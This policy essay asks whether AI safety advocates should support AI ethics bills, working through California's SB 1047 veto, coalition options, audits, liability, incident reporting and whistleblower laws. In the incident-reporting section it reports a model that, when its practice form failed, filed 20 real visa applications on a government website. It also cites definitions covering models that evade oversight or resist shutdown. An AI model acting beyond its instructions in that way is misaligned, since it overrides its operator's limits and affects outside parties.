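# Should AI safety advocates back AI ethics bills, or only bills whose aims they share?

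## The 2024 veto and the question it raised

Two groups of campaigners want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and they tend to write different bills. AI safety advocates are people and organisations concerned primarily with catastrophic or existential harm from highly capable AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control. AI ethics advocates put present harms first, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and deception. Many people worry about both. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter on the technology's risks, ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted that letter at the start of *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, its analysis of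 a bill that dealt only with the catastrophic risks.

That bill was an example of model-based regulation, which imposes duties on a model's developer based on what the model can do or what it cost to train. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable and costly general models of its time, might be used to draft a marketing plan or to help design a pathogen. Safety advocates favour regulating the developer because the developer can test the model and add safeguards before anyone else gets it, whereas someone who intends to release a pathogen will not obey a rule about permitted uses.

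Use-based regulation applies to anyone who builds or deploys AI for a given purpose, such as hiring, lending or health care. A landlord can reject tenants using a small, cheap scoring program that no law about frontier models would cover, so ethics advocates want duties on both the landlord and the firm that sold the program. California's SB 1120, also from 2024, takes this approach. It requires a health insurer that uses AI to decide whether a treatment is necessary to look at the patient's own clinical record, and it bars the software from replacing the clinician's judgement. Broader proposals would require an impact assessment, which records a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, whenever a business uses AI for "high stakes" decisions. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, sees the European Union's AI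 Act as pointing towards government rules for every industrial use. He disliked that prospect even more than he disliked the frontier bill.

Each design fails to address most of the other camp's problem. A threshold of $100 million in training costs exempts the landlord's program, and a rule for insurers does nothing to stop thieves from copying a company's dangerous model before it has any customers. So a safety advocate who supports an ethics bill usually has a reason other than its direct effect on catastrophic risk. Whether any such reason is good enough became a practical question in California in the autumn of 2024.

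### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) after talking with people in the city who worried about advanced AI. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered models that a company made by spending more than $10 million to fine-tune, or further train, one of these. No existing model met these thresholds in August 2024, according to a podcast episode on the bill by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

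The bill's central term was "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it; or other comparably serious harm. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A biased hiring tool falls well outside it, however many people the tool shut out of work.

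The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, and could not punish employees who took concerns to the authorities. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A new nine-member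 Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the definition of a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

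Earlier drafts of the bill were harsher. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024) describes a spring version that required developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Both the perjury clause and the office were gone by the end of August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring organisations, told 80,000 Hours that the AI company Anthropic had objected to a new regulator, and that California's budget deficit was another reason not to create one. He called the bill "modest", noting that it included no licences or strict liability, and said that it mostly wrote into law what the companies had already promised voluntarily. Ball thought this description absurd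 for a bill that also created an auditing industry, imposed customer checks on data centres and started a public computing programme. Both have a point, since each duty was mild but there were many of them.

### The coalition and its opponents

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, helping to draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three such sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin's employer, is the advocacy arm of a research organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth movement for AI regulation. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the gains from AI to reach more people, brought its own demand for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and startups affordable access to computing power. The final text required a consortium to design CalCompute by 2026,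 and only if the legislature provided the money. Even so, the bill that later discussion treats as the model of a narrow safety bill already included a demand from another movement.

The bill had a wide range of supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and a few startups. Late in the campaign, Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball noted with disapproval that some of these actors supported the bill even though they dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

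Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Calvin considered the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz the loudest opponent. Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worked against the bill in Sacramento, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed it. She cited a letter by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill would harm American innovation. Calvin said Li made one factual error by applying the shutdown duty to open models that anyone can download. The bill's text supports him, since "full shutdown" covered only models and copies that the developer controlled.

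Legislators were much less divided than the industry. Plural Policy, a bill-tracking service, recorded committee votes of 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 in the Senate, followed by a floor vote of 32–1. Two Assembly committees then passed the bill 8–0 and 9–1. Opposition had grown by the end of August, and the final text passed each chamber by roughly three to one.

Supporters also pointed to public opinion. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) cited a survey in which 77 per cent of California voters favoured the bill. That figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which polled 800 likely voters in May. The pollsters described a proposal under which companies would test powerful systems before release and add reasonable safeguards if the tests showed that a system could, for instance, shut down the power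 grid or help create biological weapons. Their description did not name the bill, and they offered no argument against it. The national poll that found 80 per cent support used nearly the same wording.

A fairer test came in September. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, had drawn criticism for its earlier polls, and it agreed with Ball on the questions for this one. Its report, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, prints the wording. Respondents heard the bill's name and a description of its audits, its new state board and the Attorney General's powers. They also heard opponents' fears that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely California voters, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25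 per cent opposed it.

The drop from 77 to 62 per cent was steepest among Republicans, who went from 73 per cent to 53, while Democrats went from 82 to 68. The missing counterargument may not explain all of this. In *New Poll*, an older AIPI survey, 59 per cent of voters supported SB 1047 itself and 74 per cent supported requiring safety measures for advanced models. The 77 per cent seems to reflect support for the general idea, while support for this bill seems to be around 60 per cent. Support fell further in September when the pollsters named prominent people on each side, with 48 per cent siding with the supporters and 33 per cent with the critics. A majority for the bill is well established, though it is smaller and less firm than its sponsors claimed. None of these polls measured how many voters would have held a veto against the governor.

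### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and allowed that the state might have to act without Congress, but he objected to the bill's design. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where the technology was heading.

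In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that Newsom's staff had raised neither complaint while there was time to amend it. The two complaints are consistent if Newsom wanted a law based on how AI is used, which would cover small models in sensitive settings but not large models in trivial ones. Fortune (2024) interpreted his position this way, and reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk environments that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. By his own count, Newsom had also signed 17 other AI bills that session, many of them on present harms such as deepfakes.

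Many supporters did not believe the stated reasons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed a "deep pocketed tech industry". The public record doesn't establish why Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason matters for what safety advocates should have done next. If he meant what he wrote, a bill that also covered hiring, insurance and small models stood a better chance with him than SB 1047 had. If lobbying decided it, a broader bill would gain support from more unions and civil rights groups, but it would also draw opposition from banks, hospitals and employers that use AI and don't want the added paperwork. Newsom appointed a working group with Li among its leaders, and its report later informed a narrower frontier bill, SB 53.

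### The popular front and the other choices

Soon after the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk from AI should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". The phrase "popular front" comes from the 1930s, when liberals, socialists and communists allied against fascism. Wiblin's omnibus bill would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors, AI ethics advocates and campaigners against disinformation.

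Ball answered no. He called such an alliance the cynical path and urged safety advocates to break SB 1047 into smaller bills, on audits, whistleblowers or transparency, that technology optimists could also support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had defended SB 1047 at length, agreed with Ball, though he would accept other groups' demands in a compromise that also delivered the safety provisions. The essayist Scott Alexander was more willing to bargain, and proposed comparing what Ball's side and the political left each offered and taking the better deal.

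Wiblin asked about one very large bill. Most decisions are smaller, and a safety group has more ways to respond. Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill requiring employers to file an impact assessment before using AI to screen job applicants, and an ethics group asks a safety group for help.

The safety group can endorse the bill out of solidarity, signing the letter of support and asking for nothing in return. Its members may think discrimination in hiring is wrong, or they may hope that ethics advocates will remember the favour. The actors who supported SB 1047 without believing in AI catastrophe did something similar for safety advocates.

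A safety group can instead propose an endorsement trade, in which it supports the hiring bill and the ethics group supports a separate frontier bill. The trade requires two pending bills and some trust, because one bill will usually come to a vote first, and the group whose bill has passed may lose interest in the other.

Or the two groups can merge their demands in a combined bill, so that a legislator who wants the hiring rules has to vote for the frontier rules too. This is a smaller version of Wiblin's omnibus, and the inclusion of CalCompute in SB 1047 was a modest example. Neither group can take the other's support and then fail to return it, but a single veto blocks both groups' demands.

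A fourth possibility is to put aside both groups' broader agendas and propose a narrow bill that each wants for its own reasons. Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies is a natural candidate, because an employee might have seen a failed test for biological weapons risk or a buried study of racial bias. Ball's advice to split up SB 1047 would also produce narrow bills, though he had techno-optimists in mind as the partners.

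The group can also stay silent, which saves staff time and avoids a quarrel with either side. For an organisation with two lobbyists and no expertise in employment law, silence may be the honest position. But ethics advocates who asked for the group's help will notice that they didn't get it.

Finally, it can oppose the bill if it thinks the paperwork would burden harmless uses of AI and protect hardly anyone. It would then probably testify alongside the trade associations that fought SB 1047.

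## Which rules serve both camps' aims

Before a safety group answers a request for help with a bill, it has to work out whether the bill does anything the group wants. Campaigners often settle this by saying the two camps "share an aim", a phrase they use for three different situations.

People who say the two camps have common ground sometimes mean a shared diagnosis. Some writers trace all of AI's harms to the unaccountable power of a few companies, and anyone who accepts this will see a biased tenant-screening score and a model that escapes human control as products of the same cause. Sometimes they mean a shared provision. Both camps want independent auditors, for example, the ethics camp to catch discrimination and the safety camp to catch models that help people make bioweapons. And sometimes the camps share only an opponent. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can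 Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under one heading, "The Enemy".

The two camps can back a joint bill as long as they agree on what it requires, even if their reasons differ. Legislators vote on the text, and an auditor's duties under it are the same whatever its supporters' motives. Agreeing on the cause of a problem doesn't guarantee agreement on a provision. Two groups that both blame corporate power may still disagree about whether to limit training runs or let rejected job applicants sue. A common opponent is even less help in drafting a bill, because groups can campaign together to defeat something without agreeing on what to propose afterwards.

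One way to test whether a rule serves both camps' aims is to ask whether each camp would still want the rule if it thought the other camp's worry was baseless. A safety advocate who wouldn't want it in that case may still have good reasons to support it, such as loyalty to the ethics camp or a trade with it, but the rule doesn't serve her own aim.

### Agreement without a common theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this kind of convergence an incompletely theorized agreement. People reach one when they agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on the deeper theory that would justify it. Three people can vote for the same law to protect endangered species even if one thinks humans owe duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and the third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

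Agreement on a broad principle is often less useful than agreement on particulars. Sunstein (1995) notes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that nearly everyone believes murder is wrong, yet people still disagree about abortion. Legislators who order an agency to make its rules "reasonable" have agreed on a word and left the dispute to whoever applies it. People can also share a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, while disagreeing about both its basis and affirmative action. Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particulars. When people disagree on an abstraction, he writes, "they move to a level of greater particularity". In AI policy, that would mean moving from a principle almost anyone can sign, such as "systems should be safe and fair", to a rule such as "a developer may not pay its auditor more for a clean report".

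Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and others wanted sentences that deterred crime at an acceptable cost. The members couldn't agree on a ranking and had no data linking small changes in sentences to crime rates, so they set theory aside and based the guidelines mainly on typical past sentences. Sunstein adds that those sentences may have carried ignorance or prejudice into the guidelines. Agreement on a rule doesn't make it good, so a safety group that finds a bill both camps can support still has to ask whether it would work.

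His argument also fits judges better than lobbyists, because a court has to decide the case in front of it, while a safety group can decline to back a bill. Charlotte Stix and Maas (2021) address this in *Bridging the Gap*, which applies the idea to people working on near-term and long-term AI concerns. They recommend such agreements only where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent, and they admit that some people will deny the urgency. They support cooperation with two historical cases. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, by Stix and Maas's account, missed a chance to shape policy. These cases illustrate the argument more than they prove it, since Stix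 and Maas picked them and neither involved two camps with rival bills.

Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks. The agreement may break when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement. Agreeing quickly on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better one. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on vague values, which hides their dispute and produces no policy. Stix and Maas therefore want any agreement tied to concrete actions, which for a bill means comparing drafts clause by clause.

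### Five provisions from Arnold and Toner's list

In August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, Arnold and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a list of six policies that could appeal to both camps, "each for their own reasons". The six were government expertise, measurement science, third-party audits, incident reporting, disclosure and liability. Congress has since produced enough draft text to show how much of this overlap remains when the policies are written as legislation.

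Neither camp has reason to object to Arnold and Toner's call for higher public salaries, faster hiring and proper funding for the agencies that deal with AI. They disagree about where the new staff should work. A safety advocate would want a technical office that can test frontier models. The main federal bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does something close to this by creating an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. The preceding draft would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which currently exists because a commerce secretary set it up, as the Washington Examiner explains in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An ethics advocate would send the money to the agencies that enforce employment, housing and consumer law.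 A shared clause on pay and hiring could serve all of these offices, but a shared budget line would cause conflict because money spent on a pathogen specialist can't also fund an investigator of biased rents.

The two camps' aims overlap more on measurement science. Arnold and Toner complain that developers choose their own metrics and that much risk testing relies on "red teamers", people who try to provoke bad behaviour without producing a measurement that anyone else could repeat. Both camps would fund research on reproducible tests and could accept the same sentence authorising it, but that sentence might not cover the systems that concern ethics advocates. Under the testing bill that Biometric Update describes in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but only for systems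 trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a landlord's scoring program would not be tested. To keep ethics advocates' support, the drafters would have to name discrimination tests as part of the programme and reserve some of its money for them.

Both camps want third-party audits of developers' work, but their audits involve different tasks. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 0.6. The auditor needs statistics, data on real applicants and some knowledge of employment law. The duty to obtain an audit can fall on any employer in the city that uses such a tool.

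An auditor testing whether a model could help someone make bioweapons needs biologists and secure premises. One suitable test gives some people the model and others only a search engine, then compares how far each group gets with a difficult laboratory protocol. Only a few companies make models worth testing this way. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding assessments for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would judge whether these companies had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. Ethics advocates would never accept that standard for discrimination, where an employer can't defend rejecting women by showing that the software saved more money than the women lost.

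Even so, the same rules could keep both kinds of auditor honest. The FRONTIER Act bars the developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, guarantees the auditor access to staff and records, and requires publication of a redacted report. An ethics advocate could copy these clauses into a hiring bill almost unchanged. Arnold and Toner propose a public body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies. One such body could license both kinds of auditor under separate technical standards.

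The California Democrat Sam Liccardo told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. He didn't mention ethics advocates. Companies may accept a catastrophic-risk audit more readily than one that also covers bias, although industry also complained about the auditing rules in Obernolte's earlier draft.

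**Disclosure.** Arnold and Toner would have companies reveal their training data, internal test results and risk-management practices. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. The Act also penalises knowingly false statements. Ethics advocates could use the statement of intended uses, but they would also want a summary of the training data, error rates for different groups and a notice to each person the system judges. A report on a developer's website doesn't help a patient who doesn't know that software recommended refusing her treatment. The camps could agree on the format, the penalties for lying and the limits on redaction, and each could add its own list of what developers must disclose.

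Those lists can conflict, because a federal disclosure rule can give safety advocates a new document while taking one from ethics advocates. Obernolte's package would override some state laws on how companies build models. The office of his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, told Saxena that these include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Sunstein used strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even without proof of carelessness, as an example of a rule that people support for different reasons. Some care about efficiency, others about who bears the loss or about basic rights. Arnold and Toner see AI advocates converging similarly on the idea that developers of unreasonably dangerous systems should pay for the damage. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes close to this idea. It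 would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn.

Each camp would want more than a basic duty of care. Ethics advocates worry that a rejected job applicant won't know that software harmed her, or won't find a lawyer for a small claim. They would ask for access to evidence and for a right to sue the employer as well as the developer. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Edward Markey, would let individuals sue when an algorithm violates their rights under the bill. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced. For safety advocates, the problem is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less than it should, and nobody may be left to sue. They would ask for compulsory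 insurance or for penalties that apply before anyone is hurt. A basic duty of care can support both sets of additions, but most of the value lies in the additions.

None of these federal bills had become law by the autumn of 2026. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in early January. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which will give each camp another chance to ask for changes.

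### Drafting an incident-reporting duty

Arnold and Toner wanted a public, government-funded system for tracking AI incidents, with investigative powers like those in aviation. Whether such a system would serve both camps depends on how "incident" is defined.

Two cases, one real and one hypothetical, show the difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In the hypothetical case, a retailer's hiring software unlawfully screens out thousands of older applicants over a year, and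 no individual applicant notices anything unusual.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading definitions of an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) definition covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property or the environment, and breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights. The EU's AI Act covers similar but more serious harms. Both definitions apply only after harm has happened. American texts from 2026 start from the model's behaviour. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons design. The FRONTIER Act lists stolen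 weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Voluntary guidance that federal agencies published in October defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

| Definition | Model files real visa forms, no harm | Hiring tool unlawfully rejects older applicants |
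|---|---|---|
| OECD | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Arguable | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguable, as the bill doesn't define "loss of control" | No |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Probably | No |

No definition in the table clearly covers both events. A duty that did so might require a company to report when:

- an AI system that it develops or deploys contributes to death, serious injury, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure;
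- such a system breaches a law that protects civil, labour or consumer rights, including a breach that shows only in a pattern of many decisions;
- a frontier model takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past its operator's limits, or someone steals its weights, even if nobody outside the company is hurt;
- only luck prevented a serious physical harm or a loss of control.

The opening clause serves both camps' aims. The rights clause borrows from the OECD and European definitions, and its reference to patterns is important. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how an event reaches a public database only if someone detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it. Sudden, dramatic harm to an individual easily passes these steps, while harm spread thinly across a population tends to be missed. A duty to report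 "events" would repeat that bias even if its definition mentioned discrimination. So the employer, which holds the applicants' data, should have to report what an audit finds.

The control clause follows the October guidance, and the luck clause adapts a provision in Moran's bill for cases where something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. Safety advocates need both clauses because they want to learn from failures before anyone dies. They would also want failures reported quickly. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for most reports, and Moran's bill allows seven days. A statistical finding about hiring takes longer to confirm, so the drafters could set deadlines of 72 hours for control failures and 30 days for patterns of discrimination.

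Companies shouldn't be the only source of reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, and CSET researchers recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. For safety advocates, the only drawback of extending the public channel to rights breaches would be that it takes some of the agency's time. Both camps could also use the same form, since the CSET template covers the type of incident, the severity of the harm, the people affected and the technical circumstances.

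Even if the camps agreed on the definition, secrecy could still prevent a deal. Moran's bill exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars their use as evidence against the developer that filed them. Governments couldn't use them to regulate the developer either, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to threats to national security or public safety. Plaintiffs could still rely on facts they obtained independently. This protection encourages candour, but as Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew is what a plaintiff would want. Two groups concerned with advanced AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, praised the bill in statements that the Gladewater Mirror printed in *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A civil rights lawyer would see the bill as letting a company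 seal the best evidence of its own discrimination. The drafters could resolve this by shielding reports of near misses and harmless control failures, while leaving reports of harm open to the people harmed and their lawyers.

If a legislator in committee replaced the joint definition with the FRONTIER Act's "critical safety incident", ethics advocates would have no reason to keep supporting the bill. The Act's "catastrophic risk" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed type. The hiring tool wouldn't qualify even if it rejected every older applicant in the country. The OECD definition would lose safety advocates' support, because the visa applications harmed nobody and would go unreported. A definition covering any actual or potential harm would keep both camps in theory. The AI Incident Database, a public collection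 of reports, uses roughly that breadth, but a legal duty that broad would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports and encourage companies to challenge it in court.

The joint draft's rights and control clauses are largely two separate duties, with different companies reporting different things for different reasons. The camps share the system for reporting and investigation: the form, the public channel, the investigators and the rule that companies must preserve their logs. Whether this justifies a joint bill depends on how hard it would be for either camp to get that system alone, which has changed since 2024. Arnold and Toner expected serious opposition to incident tracking and thought that pressure from both camps might overcome it. In October 2026, after a string of incidents, the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose such events immediately, and a process for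 reporting them to federal officials was soon in preparation. Safety advocates are getting a version of their half of the draft without the ethics camp's half, but it lacks the force of a statute, so they still have a reason to bargain for a bill.

### Whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties, could protect both an engineer who reports a hidden bioweapons test and an analyst who reports a buried bias study. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

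The part about violations of law serves ethics advocates, since federal law already forbids discrimination in hiring and lending. Safety advocates benefit from the part about dangers because much of what they fear breaks no law. Each camp would want its part even if it thought the other's worries were foolish. Including contractors also helps both camps, because outside specialists test models for dangerous abilities and poorly paid contractors label training data.

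A whistleblower bill is less likely to serve both camps if its sponsor narrows it. California's SB 53 mainly protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risk or breaches of that law, which leaves out the analyst with the bias study. A bill that protected only reports of illegal conduct would leave out the engineer if no law required the hidden test. Even Grassley's version wouldn't clearly cover an analyst who finds a disparity that is unfair but lawful. Ethics advocates could accept that gap because most whistleblower laws share it, but they couldn't accept a bill limited to frontier models and catastrophic risk.

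### Chatbots used by children

Rules for children's chatbots are popular, but it is much harder to see how they serve the safety camp's aims. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. These provisions address deception and emotional harm to young users, which are central concerns for many ethics advocates. But the ethics camp isn't united. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose age verification because it makes people hand over identity documents or face scans to use ordinary services.

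A safety advocate who believed that chatbots did children no harm would have no reason to want age checks or reminders that the user is talking to software. Stix and Maas list protection from opaque influence over people's beliefs among the aims that both camps share. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would worry about a system able to manipulate millions of adults, but neither rule does anything about that danger.

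A bill could serve both camps by requiring developers to test, before release, whether a model starts to encourage self-harm during a very long conversation, to fix it if so, and to report later failures. Ethics advocates would get protection for vulnerable users. Safety advocates would get practice in checking whether a developer's limits on a model hold up under pressure, and a regulator with the power to question developers about those limits. The benefit to safety advocates is modest, since a test for self-harm conversations reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or whether its weights could be stolen. But it would give them a reason to support the rule even if they didn't share the ethics camp's reasons.

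A safety group may also be tempted to support the GUARD Act to stay on good terms with Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the frontier testing bill that would require developers to hand over their code and weights. The group should judge that support as a favour to the two senators. If it considered only the act's text, it could support the testing clause and take no position on age verification.

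## The case for backing each other's bills

A safety group that endorses an ethics bill as a favour is betting that it will benefit in return. Supporters of this approach usually argue that the technology industry opposes both camps, that neither can beat it alone, and that each will return the support it gets. They also argue that a flawed ethics bill does the safety side little harm, since the burdens fall on employers and landlords. If all of this is true, a safety group should endorse nearly every ethics bill that it doesn't think harmful.

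Some safety advocates don't need a strategic argument for backing an ethics bill. A software developer in California once lost three weeks' pay because an error in his employer's data led an automated system to fire him and lock him out of the building. Anyone who thinks a person should have checked first can support a bill requiring that check for that reason alone. The strategic argument is for advocates with a small staff and one overriding worry, who want to know whether endorsing the bill will also help with that worry. The argument's defenders say it would, but they disagree about why.

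### Company power as the common cause

The most sweeping argument is that AI safety and AI ethics advocates already want the same thing. On this view, people choose which AI systems to build and deploy, and a handful of companies make the most important of these choices for everyone else, with little oversight. This holds whether their models turn out to be crude text generators that entrench prejudice or the forerunners of a superintelligence, so both camps should try to curb those companies by slowing their research, deflating their hype and exposing their plans to public scrutiny. People who hold this view often cite solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), which they say fairly small coalitions have held back for a decade or more.

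If they are right, it hardly matters whether the ethics camp returns the support, because any win for that camp weakens the source of the danger. But that depends on whom the ethics camp's bills regulate. California's AB 1018, the broadest such bill of 2025, covered automated systems that help make "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, health care, credit, education and government services. Developers would have had to test these systems for accuracy and bias. The organisations using them, mostly employers, hospitals, landlords and public agencies, would have had to tell people about the software, let them correct wrong information and hear their appeals. In September 2025 the bill's author removed generative AI from it, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Had the bill passed in that form, it would have left the frontier companies' power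 about where it was, because generative AI is what they sell.

The diagnosis better supports other measures its defenders also propose, such as competition law, liability for harmful outputs and limits on computing power. Accepting it gives a safety advocate reason to back those measures, but no particular reason to back a hiring bill.

The argument also doesn't fully account for catastrophic risk. A company with honest managers and an attentive regulator could still lose control of a model that nobody fully understands, and so could a government laboratory. Defenders can answer that an accountable company would at least move more slowly. That is plausible, but it means only that accountability helps with safety, not that it is enough. And the geoengineering case, like the opposition to genetically modified crops that defenders also cite, involved people trying to stop a technology, which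 opponents can do without agreeing on the text of a law.

### The coal plant and the artists

Another defence doesn't depend on shared aims. An environmental group that wants to stop a new coal-fired power station because of its carbon emissions, for example, would be foolish not to help local residents who oppose it for other reasons. The residents don't care about carbon, but they are furious that the plant will spoil their view, and they have found that the developer never got proper planning permission. Their lawsuits and protests cost the developer money and delay the project, and since other sites are hard to find, the developer may abandon it. The residents are doing most of the work, and some of them may end up caring about the climate.

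The analogy comes from an argument that safety advocates with money to spare should help pay for lawsuits by artists and writers whose work AI companies had copied to train their models. A court that forced every company to respect copyright might slow all of them at once, and more people would support that than a halt to AI development.

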